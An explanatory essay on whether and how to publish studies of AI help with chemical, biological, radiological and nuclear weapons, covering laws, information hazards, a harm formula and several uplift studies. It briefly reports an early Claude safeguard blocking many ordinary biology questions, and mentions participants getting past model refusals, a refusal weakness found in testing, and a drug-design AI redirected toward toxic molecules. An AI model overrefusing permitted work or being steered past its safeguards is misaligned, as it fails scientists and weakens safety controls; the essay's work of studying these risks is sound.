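# Exempting scientific publications on AI and CBRN weapons risk: transparency and information hazards

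## Papers on AI and CBRN weapons, and the laws they can meet

As AI systems have become better at science, researchers, institutes and companies have begun to publish studies of whether these systems could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Regulators and the public learn from these studies how large the risk is, but an attacker might also learn something from them. The legal questions are which laws can apply to such a study and whether any of those laws should exempt it.

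Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to decide how much to publish of their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave hard biology questions to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some participants could use several large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), and the rest had only the internet. On a virology troubleshooting test, participants with models averaged 28%, those without averaged 5%, and experts without models scored 22%.

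The team published average scores, the names and formats of the tests, the models involved, and the share of participants with models who gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards (89.6%). This is more than a one-sentence statement that models help novices with virology, but less than the full set of questions, answers and model responses. In a closing statement, the team conceded that its finding might draw attention to a hazard, but argued that concealing it would hold back governance and access controls. The team wrote that it had left out "any operational or instructional detail that could facilitate misuse". Its justification is ethical and cites an American biosecurity advisory board but no statute.

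The extent of the danger is disputed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory in which access to language models did not improve the main outcome. However, so few people in either group completed the tasks that the result does little to resolve the dispute.

### The vocabulary of the studies

Knowledge is dual-use when people can use it for both good and harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, gave the usual example in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026): the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

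Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. The gap between 5% and 28% is uplift on a written test. A capability evaluation tests what the AI system can do, here on tasks relevant to CBRN weapons, and often involves no human participant. The two can give different results. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. Both also measure performance on substitute tasks. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology from end to end, because nobody can run a trial in which a person builds a bioweapon.

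A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers usually define the term by the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, and it includes the model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for two levels of biological capability. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) highlighted some of the newer tests. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 results that academics had not yet made public. In another, it worked through a simulated laboratory procedure on three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. Much of this material could appear in a scientific paper, but no journal reviewed it.

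### Who writes them and where they appear

Researchers from Scale AI (a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers), SecureBio (an independent evaluator of biological risk), Oxford and Berkeley wrote the novice study. They posted it on a preprint server, where papers appear before peer review. Other academics publish in journals. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a warning in *Science* by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and four other universities. Think tanks such as RAND issue policy reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, built the software that Zhang and colleagues used to run some of their tests on models. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

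Evaluators often write two versions of a report for different readers. SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report to the company on 13 November, four days before the public release. On 2 December it posted a summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), in its newsletter, with a link to a longer technical report on its site. In the summary, SecureBio reports that it found a weakness in an early version's refusals and that OpenAI later supplied a version that refused every request on that test.

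Much of this literature is never published in a journal, so an exemption for "peer-reviewed articles" would leave out the novice study as posted, SecureBio's report and every system card.

### How developers rate the risk

Developers now treat chemical and biological misuse as a present concern and limit access to their models because of it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter model Sol "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below "Critical", the top of the company's scale. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI had given the same rating in October to GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of an earlier model that refuses fewer biology questions and is available only to organisations the company approves.

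Anthropic uses two thresholds of its own. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds. In its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. The blogger thezvi reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing the November card, that the successor, Mythos 5.2, did not reach CB-2 either. Anthropic offers the model to the public as Fable, with strong biology safeguards. Organisations in biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

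These are companies' judgements of their own products, and the boundaries between levels are not sharply defined. thezvi agreed with the CB-2 decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed it. There is little evidence of actual misuse so far. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens reported that the company saw these cases as evidence of dual-use research by state-linked actors who evade its access controls, not as a sign that an AI-assisted attack was imminent. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk.

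The ratings also leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's CB thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's card tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and self-improvement. In contrast, the tightest controls on sharing information in American law concern nuclear weapons.

### Three kinds of law

Some laws forbid people from communicating weapons knowledge or require a licence to do so. They can apply to anyone, including professors and companies, and most are much older than language models. Three examples are in force in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts the communication of certain nuclear weapons data. Export control rules require a licence before a person sends certain technical information abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the country. A federal criminal statute forbids teaching someone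 to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the pupil intends to use it for one.

A publication exemption lets people publish information without the prohibition, licence requirement or liability that a communication law would otherwise impose. American export control already has one for published information and fundamental research. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish its results and nobody has restricted it for proprietary or national security reasons.

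AI statutes mostly do something else. They regulate developers, and at the federal level in the United States the main schemes are still proposals:

- Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, describe the Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, which would impose transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting on developers of advanced AI.
- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models.
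- Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it, the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

Rules of this sort apply to a model or a company's conduct, and an exemption determines which systems and firms they cover. Research exemptions work this way, by taking research, or systems built for it, out of a law's scope. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the spring of 2026, Tennessee legislators added similar exemptions for systems used in academic research to a bill, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed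 after White House feedback*.

The European exemption is for AI systems built solely for research, so it would not cover the commercial chatbots that Zhang and colleagues tested. Even when a research exemption does cover a system, it does not necessarily settle whether the team may publish what the system produced. A rule that protects publication, in turn, does not give anyone permission to run the experiment.

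Disclosure laws, unlike communication laws, compel developers to publish, so an exemption from them is permission to withhold information. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on new models. Besides adding carve-outs for academic systems, amendments to the Tennessee bill replaced full internal disclosure with public summaries of safety practices, as StateScoop reported. Only the second change affects what a company must reveal. Developers have also set some of their own rules on withholding information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the scope of redactions among the changes to the company's safety policy. A university that wants freedom to publish and a company that wants freedom to redact may both ask for "an exemption for sensitive research", but they would need clauses with opposite effects.

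These laws do not clearly cover outside evaluators. Anthropic's draft would require them to register with the Department of Commerce and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. An evaluator that also publishes papers would then have to warn the government privately of such a risk, regardless of what it published.

### Whether any AI law exempts these papers

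No enacted or pending AI law is known to expressly exempt scientific papers on CBRN capabilities. This finding is provisional because it rests on searches and summaries, not the full text of every law, and a summary can easily omit an exception contained in a definition. Several pending bills deal with biology more directly, including the Web of Biological Data Act and the Scale Biology Act, which OpenAI endorsed in September according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. Their definitions would be a sensible place to look for an exemption.

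The gap most likely exists because drafters saw nothing to exempt, though this is an inference. A statute that requires large developers to test their models and publish safety plans does not forbid a university team to publish a paper. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) similarly found that ten state bills regulate developers rather than researchers. It also found that none has a safe harbour (protection from liability for people who meet stated conditions) for security research done with an AI model's help. One of the bills, in Michigan, lists a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among the critical risks that a developer must plan for. Disclose.io worries that such wording can discourage research even though it places no duty on researchers.

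The same could happen in biology, because a developer that must prevent CBRN misuse will restrict what its models tell users, including scientists. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, and the company cut those false blocks by about 85% in August, Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI's access terms for GPT-Rosalind-6 require customers to have qualified people review the model's results before those results inform experiments or publications, according to Infobae. An exemption from a statute would ordinarily leave that requirement in place, because it comes from the company's terms.

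## Information hazards and how to weigh them

Zhang and colleagues conceded that their finding might draw attention to a danger. This kind of risk is called an information hazard, which Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defined as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wanted to catalogue such harms. His categories help people notice a risk, but they cannot settle whether to publish because he did not try to measure the harms or compare them with the benefits of knowledge.

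Four of the categories matter most for research on AI and weapons:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the thought of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can have the same effect.
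- An attention hazard comes from pointing at ideas or data that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options, and a warning about the worst of them shortens the search.
- A template hazard comes from presenting an example that others can imitate, such as a bad role model or a rival firm's way of organising its work.

One study can create all four types of information hazard. A model's correct answer to a sensitive laboratory question is a data hazard. A finding that a model can do a step people thought needed an expert may be an idea hazard, and a headline about that finding may be an attention hazard. A detailed description of how the team divided a weapons-related project into questions for the model is a template hazard.

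Information can be hazardous without being classified, and an open journal can publish it. Classification is a legal status, which a government can give to information whose release would only embarrass officials.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, although falsehoods can also do harm. This distinction matters for AI evaluations because models mix right answers with wrong ones, and a wrong answer may waste an attacker's time. Expert grades let a reader see which answers are reliable, so a graded set of answers is more hazardous than an ungraded one.

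Guards can count and lock up a dangerous object, such as a vial of a pathogen, but anyone can copy information and nobody can recall it. Physical hazards and information hazards can also increase each other. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, partly because a practical demonstration can make the information hazard worse. A model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a borderline case because people can copy them like information and use them like a tool.

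### The al-Qaeda memo

An al-Qaeda message from 1999 is a historical example of the attention hazard. On 15 April, Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, about a book he had been reading. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of "these weapons" only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simply people could make them. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quoted the passage in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009), taking it from an article in The Atlantic by Alan Cullison, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had obtained the files.

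The message became public after Cullison bought two computers. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which relayed his account, he paid $1,100 for them, and thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's office in Kabul the night before the city fell in November 2001. The desktop held nearly a thousand text documents. There is some corroboration that the weapons programme existed, because searchers found an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar and letters to Zawahiri from a Pakistani microbiologist who was working on anthrax for him.

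The message supports a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from it. In a book excerpt on 911plus, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen takes "these weapons" to mean chemical and biological weapons, not biological weapons alone. Sources also disagree about what prompted al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Pita and Gunaratna raise the possibility that Zawahiri had in mind a 1997 television appearance in which the American defence secretary held up a bag of sugar to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington.

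Two accounts of what followed also differ, though neither describes an attack. Pita and Gunaratna describe a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 whose first scientist never obtained a dangerous strain. The Los Angeles Times' more alarming *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* reports that materials found in Afghanistan showed the group was only a few years from an anthrax weapon.

Later writers have strengthened the story. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, states that Zawahiri started the programme in 2001, replicated methods from journal articles, and was guided entirely by open literature.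 But the article by Pita and Gunaratna, which it cites, dates the start to 1999, treats the journal articles as references that Zawahiri hoped someone would obtain, and does not mention replication.

So the memo is fair evidence that public alarm steered a hostile group's interest, but it does little to show that scientific papers made the group more capable. It still raises a problem for AI research, because the alarm Zawahiri described was about how easy the weapons were to make. A study reporting that chatbots help novices can convey much the same message in its headline, however carefully the details are removed.

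### From dangerous materials to dangerous information

Lewis and colleagues argued that biosecurity rules focus on materials, such as lists of dangerous agents, while information is increasingly the greater concern. They did not think a single scale from openness to secrecy could capture the problem. Much biological information is dual-use, most of it builds on what is already public, and its danger depends on who reads it.

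One of the three cases Lewis and colleagues examined is a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. Defenders of publication replied that without the paper, other laboratories could unknowingly make the same mistake, and some experts credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Another case dates from 2011, when an American advisory board recommended against publishing papers by two teams that had made a bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals. Lewis and colleagues consider that dispute largely unresolved, because knowing the mutations could help both a malicious reader and health officials watching for a natural pandemic.

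The third case shows how secrecy can do harm. In 2013 a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld the genetic sequence with a journal's consent. Withholding it limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the team's on how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked, so the secrecy had shielded what was probably an error from scrutiny.

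The team drew advice from these cases that applies well beyond biology. The hazard of a piece of information depends on how much it adds to what is already widely available. If a harmful project needs several pieces, each one is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous. The hazard also depends on the likely readers. A few sophisticated adversaries will probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it adds little risk. Publication is riskier when there are many unskilled adversaries, because most of them may never make even an easy discovery alone. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend releasing information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers, which is often something between full publication and silence.

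### Five levels of detail

A publication about AI and CBRN weapons can reveal up to five levels of detail, and how useful each level is depends on whether the reader is an attacker, a defender or a scientist who wants to check the result.

| Level | Attacker | Defender | Scientist checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: the main result, such as average scores | A sign that AI models are worth trying | The size of the problem, often enough to decide whether to act | Almost nothing to check |
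| Method: who took part, what they did, how the team scored it | Hints about which approaches work, especially against safeguards | Grounds for trusting the result, and a way to repeat the test on the next model | Enough to judge the design and run a similar study |
| Test material: questions and answer keys | A list of the problems experts find hard, perhaps with solutions | A ready-made test for other models | The means to run the same test |
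| Model outputs: what the system answered | Possibly the help itself | Examples of what a safeguard must catch | The means to check the scoring |
| Working artefacts: code, data and model weights | A tool that may need little further skill | A tool for building and testing defences | Full reproduction |

The method is the hardest level to judge because it includes both harmless and sensitive facts. Knowing the number of participants does not help an attacker, but knowing how testers got past a model's refusals might. A team can separate the two kinds of facts, as Zhang and colleagues did.

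Apart from any risk from attackers, publishing test material lets a developer train its model to do well on the questions or to appear harmless. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, recommends keeping evaluation resources secure to make such gaming harder. However, this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were any good.

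Crawford, Adamson and Ladish observe in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that, for some ideas, a researcher can get almost all the benefit and avoid most of the risk by telling one key person. Under tiered access, which builds on this idea, a team publishes the finding and most of the method but shares the test material and outputs only with vetted people.

### A formula for harm and benefit

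A simple formula makes the weighing explicit:

added expected harm = N × Δp × H

Publishing a paper adds an expected harm of roughly N × Δp × H, where N is the number of capable, ill-intentioned readers, Δp is the increase in each one's chance of success, and H is the harm that one success would do. The approximation is good when the chances of success are small. The benefits to weigh against this harm are the expected harm that publication prevents, for example by leading a developer to repair a safeguard, and the work's scientific value.

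Δp compares a person who has read the paper with one who has not, when both could already use the model, so it differs from uplift, though the two are easily confused. A study may find enormous uplift and add almost nothing to an attacker's chances, because the attacker could already get that help from the model.

The formula also treats N as fixed, but an attention hazard, such as the one in Zawahiri's memo, raises it. If publication raises the number of people trying from N₀ to N₁ and each person's chance from p₀ to p₁, the added harm is (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) × H.

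N is uncertain, but history suggests it is small. Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that Aum Shinrikyo had recruited scientists and could draw on hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its Tokyo attack killed 13 people. The Islamic State controlled a population larger than New York City's but produced only weak mustard gas. Terrorists mostly prefer guns and vehicles, which are easier to use. However, Bergen thinks AI could lower the barriers, and many terrorists are educated enough to take advantage. In a study of 79 people behind five major attacks, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had taken scientific or technical degrees.

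This example uses invented numbers to show how the estimates combine. A team is deciding whether to publish its full method. It guesses that 20 capable and ill-intentioned people would read it, that doing so would raise each one's chance of carrying out an attack by 1 in 100,000, and that an attack would kill 10,000 people. Publishing would therefore add 20 × 0.00001 × 10,000, or 2, expected deaths. The team also guesses that 100 people will try such an attack whether or not it publishes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, for a total of 100 expected deaths. If publication leads developers to improve their safeguards and so prevents 5% of those deaths, it would save 5 lives, for a net saving of 3.

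Doubling the number of readers raises the harm to 4 deaths, which is still less than the 5 lives saved. Changing the death toll of an attack doesn't affect the conclusion, because it multiplies both sides. Δp matters most because even a good estimate could be off by a factor of ten. The added harm is 0.2 deaths if Δp is 1 in a million, and 20 if it is 1 in 10,000, in which case publishing looks like a serious mistake. Publishing does more harm than good once Δp exceeds 1 in 40,000. The next least certain figure is the 5% of the toll that publication is assumed to prevent. If it prevented only 1%, it would save one life but cause two deaths.

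Lewis and colleagues advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. In the invented example, if the team considers all three values of Δp equally likely, the average added harm is 7.4 deaths, which exceeds the benefit even though the middle guess favoured publishing. A supporter of publication can fairly reply that the benefit is uncertain too, and that one well-timed warning might prevent far more than 5% of the toll.

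### When AI systems read the literature

One intermediate option Lewis and colleagues discussed was to rely on obscurity. Specialists write in jargon, and much laboratory skill is never written down, so a team could publish a result without pointing out how someone might misuse it. In 2018, before the public had chatbots that could explain technical papers, Lewis and colleagues warned that this protection might weaken as the scientific literature became more accessible.

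A language model can translate jargon and combine results from papers that no single reader would have found. A paper now reaches people who never open it, through models that trained on it or found it in a search, so N may be larger than the journal's readership suggests. Models could raise or lower Δp. A partial result that was fairly safe because the other pieces were scattered across several fields becomes more hazardous when a model can collect them. But if a model can already work out a result from older papers, a new paper that states it adds little.

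The sensible comparison is therefore with what an attacker could get from available models, rather than from published sources. This comparison is hard to make. Bergen reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction and that 15 gave information beyond what was public, but he does not explain how the testers decided what was public. A combination of facts may appear nowhere in print even though each fact does, a problem courts have also faced.

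Reading also has limits. Zawahiri sent Atef a list of references, but told him that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. The laboratory trials test whether a model can stand in for that specialist, and the mid-2025 trial did not show that it could. If later models can, withholding a new paper will probably protect less than it used to, because papers already published cannot be taken back. Controls on what models will answer would then matter more.

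### Who decides

The calculation so far covers a single team, but several groups often reach similar results at about the same time, as the two bird flu laboratories did. Any one of them can release the information by publishing, even if all the others hold back. If each of n groups independently publishes with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten groups at 10% each, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

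Suppose ten groups could each publish the same hazardous finding, and each has a 10% chance of deciding to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. In this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, the group that most underestimates the harm decides for everyone, even if all ten honestly try to judge whether publication would do more harm than good. Groups that share the same training and guidelines will tend to agree, which lowers the 65%, and if they agreed perfectly it would fall to 10%. The usual remedy is for a group to consult the others before it publishes and to take their restraint as evidence that it may have missed something.

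The same arithmetic can keep too much research unpublished when everyone involved must approve. Suppose a paper needs approval from ten people, including co-authors, a funder, a journal editor and the company whose model the team tested. If each objects independently with a probability of 10%, the paper appears only 35% of the time, and the person who most overestimates the harm decides. Other groups' silence is also weak evidence that a finding is dangerous when nobody knows the reason for it. They may never have made the finding, or it may have embarrassed them. Bostrom himself noted that policies to restrict information have often served special interests and that clumsy suppression draws attention to the information. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist.

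A team that withholds a paper can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. This justifies some delay while the team seeks advice, though not an indefinite one, since delaying a defence leaves people exposed in the meantime. Consulting colleagues seems a better answer to the unilateralist's curse than habitual silence, because they can correct a team that is too fearful as well as one that is too confident.

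### The Meselson Center's framework

Atanda and colleagues turned these considerations into a procedure for the Meselson Center's own research on biological risk, including work on AI. Their framework has not been peer reviewed. While drafting a proposal, the lead researcher completes a ten-question form, which typically takes under half an hour. Its questions cover what hazardous information the project might generate, who could exploit it, and what benefits the world would lose if the team withheld it. A second form, with 16 questions, is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publishing.

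Some of the answers are scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequences. The team averages and adjusts them, then places the project on a five-by-five grid that leads to one of four outcomes:

- At low risk, the research goes ahead without restrictions.
- At intermediate risk, the team publishes its results without hazardous material, such as the methodology or sensitive datasets.
- At high risk, it does the research but shares the results only with selected people who need them.
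- At critical risk, it does not do the research.

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group. Managers use these groupings as a starting point and also weigh the written answers and the benefits. In hard cases, they can convene a review board of inside and outside experts.

The second outcome, removing the whole methodology, is a large step for a study of AI capabilities. It takes away most of what another scientist needs to judge the finding, when the hazard may lie in a few paragraphs about safeguards. The grid is also weakest for unlikely but grave events, which are the most difficult cases in this subject. Atanda and colleagues warn that it puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold, and they recommend direct calculations for such events. All three values of Δp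 in the invented example would receive the lowest likelihood score, even though they led to opposite decisions.

The review board only advises, and the Center makes every decision itself. The procedure can therefore make the Center more careful, but it cannot stop another institution with the same result from publishing first.

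## What researchers have published and what they have withheld

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how easily someone could misuse the software of a small American drug-discovery company. The software proposes new molecules and normally marks down those it predicts to be toxic. The researchers made it favour predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules it predicted to be even more toxic than those agents.

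The team published this finding with a general account of the method, but withheld the new structures and the operational detail. It did not make any of the molecules. The team wanted to warn others in drug discovery, few of whom had thought of their work as relevant to weapons.

According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system, but not that the molecules were toxic, because nobody made or tested them. The withheld list of molecules was therefore probably less useful to an attacker than its length suggests. The idea that such a small change was enough to redirect the system was more hazardous, and the team could not have removed it from the paper without also removing the warning.

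### Test questions kept off the internet

Teams that study language models most often withhold the test. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues at SecureBio and other organisations published in 2025, originally had 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer picks out all the true ones and no false ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test appeared, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

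In this format, someone guessing at random would get a question with five statements right about 3% of the time. Novices working without models in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 5%, which is not far above chance.

The test's developers published the scores and explained how they wrote the questions, but they share the full set only with AI companies and other evaluators. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. A leak would therefore do less harm than the subject suggests, but it would still spoil the test, because the answers are not meant to be available online.

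Two of the eight sets of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, had questions on the internet, and a few participants found the exact ones they had been asked. The team stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. It kept LAB-Bench, where participants could find very few of the questions, and asked them not to look at the answers. The team gave each unpublished test a code name, had participants agree not to share the questions, and kept the answers from the authors who collected the data.

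When a test is kept secret, readers cannot tell whether two scores come from the same version. By November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described the full virology test as having 279 questions, not 322. Its own result excludes another 172 that require images, which leaves 107. Experts averaged 21.1% on this text-only subset, close to the original figure, and the report warns against treating its result as a score on the whole test. Only people with access to the test can compare the two versions and judge whether the later one is easier for a model.

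### Uplift on written and computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people to measure uplift. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long coding task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

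Participants with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On a test about handling human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for participants without models and 31.0% for experts. The exception was a long virology design task, on which participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The team suspects that giving everyone the key scientific paper made the task too similar for both groups. It also disclosed that it had accidentally left an instruction out of the participants' version, so it had to grade part of their work on seven criteria instead of ten.

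Novices with models were roughly 3.4 times as accurate as those without, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The abstract overstates this large gain by saying they were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. People repeat a paper's findings more than the rest of it, so an inflated finding adds to the attention hazard without giving regulators any more information.

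The 89.6% figure on safeguards is weaker than it looks. It comes from language models that labelled what participants wrote, and it would include anyone who never met a safeguard or met one and did not mention it. The labels also record a refusal by a language model for 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of participants in the condition without them, so at least this label must have picked up something other than refusals.

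Readers can notice this problem because the team published its tables of labels. To resolve it, they would need the participants' notes and conversations, but the paper gives only aggregated results from those. Withholding them is reasonable because the conversations may contain the material most useful to an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking one of the study's most quoted claims.

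The team called its principle for publishing "informed openness". It said that how much the gains matter in a laboratory is an urgent open question.

### A laboratory trial with a null result

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use language models. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no instruction in biology.

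Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembles the way scientists build a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so they cannot have caused the result.

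The other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. When the team pooled all five tasks after the trial, it estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

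The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core sequence. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, but better evidence that they did not make the work easy.

Active Site published much more of its method than most teams in this field. The paper describes each task, how staff judged success, which models participants used and which websites the team blocked, and anyone can download the plans and the analysis code. Active Site could release this much because it used harmless organisms and deliberately chose unconnected tasks, so that completing them would not be a step towards a dangerous virus.

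This design made the trial less realistic. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and the team simplified some of the tasks. A team that uses harmless substitutes can publish its methods, but it measures the danger somewhat less accurately.

The conversations were again not made public. The team logged participants' searches and their exchanges with models, but its statement on available data lists only the planning documents. According to the paper's summary of the exchanges, participants readily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. SecureBio and RAND, which had both helped with the study, later analysed the transcripts, but outsiders still have to rely on the summaries.

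An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised its publication. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, and nothing suggests that they influenced the result. Having an industry representative on the board that approved publication would be more worrying if the trial had found a large effect.

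### What the public gained from it

Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and mostly small or short, so governments had little evidence besides written tests. The trial gave them a baseline by showing that about one novice in 17 completed the core sequence after eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with or without AI models. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted much higher success rates in a survey, 27% with models and 12% without.

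Some smaller findings were just as informative, and a regulator could not have learned them from test scores alone. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to assess, which suggests that more practised users might get more help.

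If Active Site had not published its disappointing result, the public record for February 2026 would have included the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks, but no laboratory results to weigh against them. This is a reason to publish null results even if they are not harmless. The attention hazard also seems smaller here, because a report that almost everyone failed may deter would-be attackers. The figures on individual steps show where beginners get stuck, but anyone who tried the work would soon find that out.

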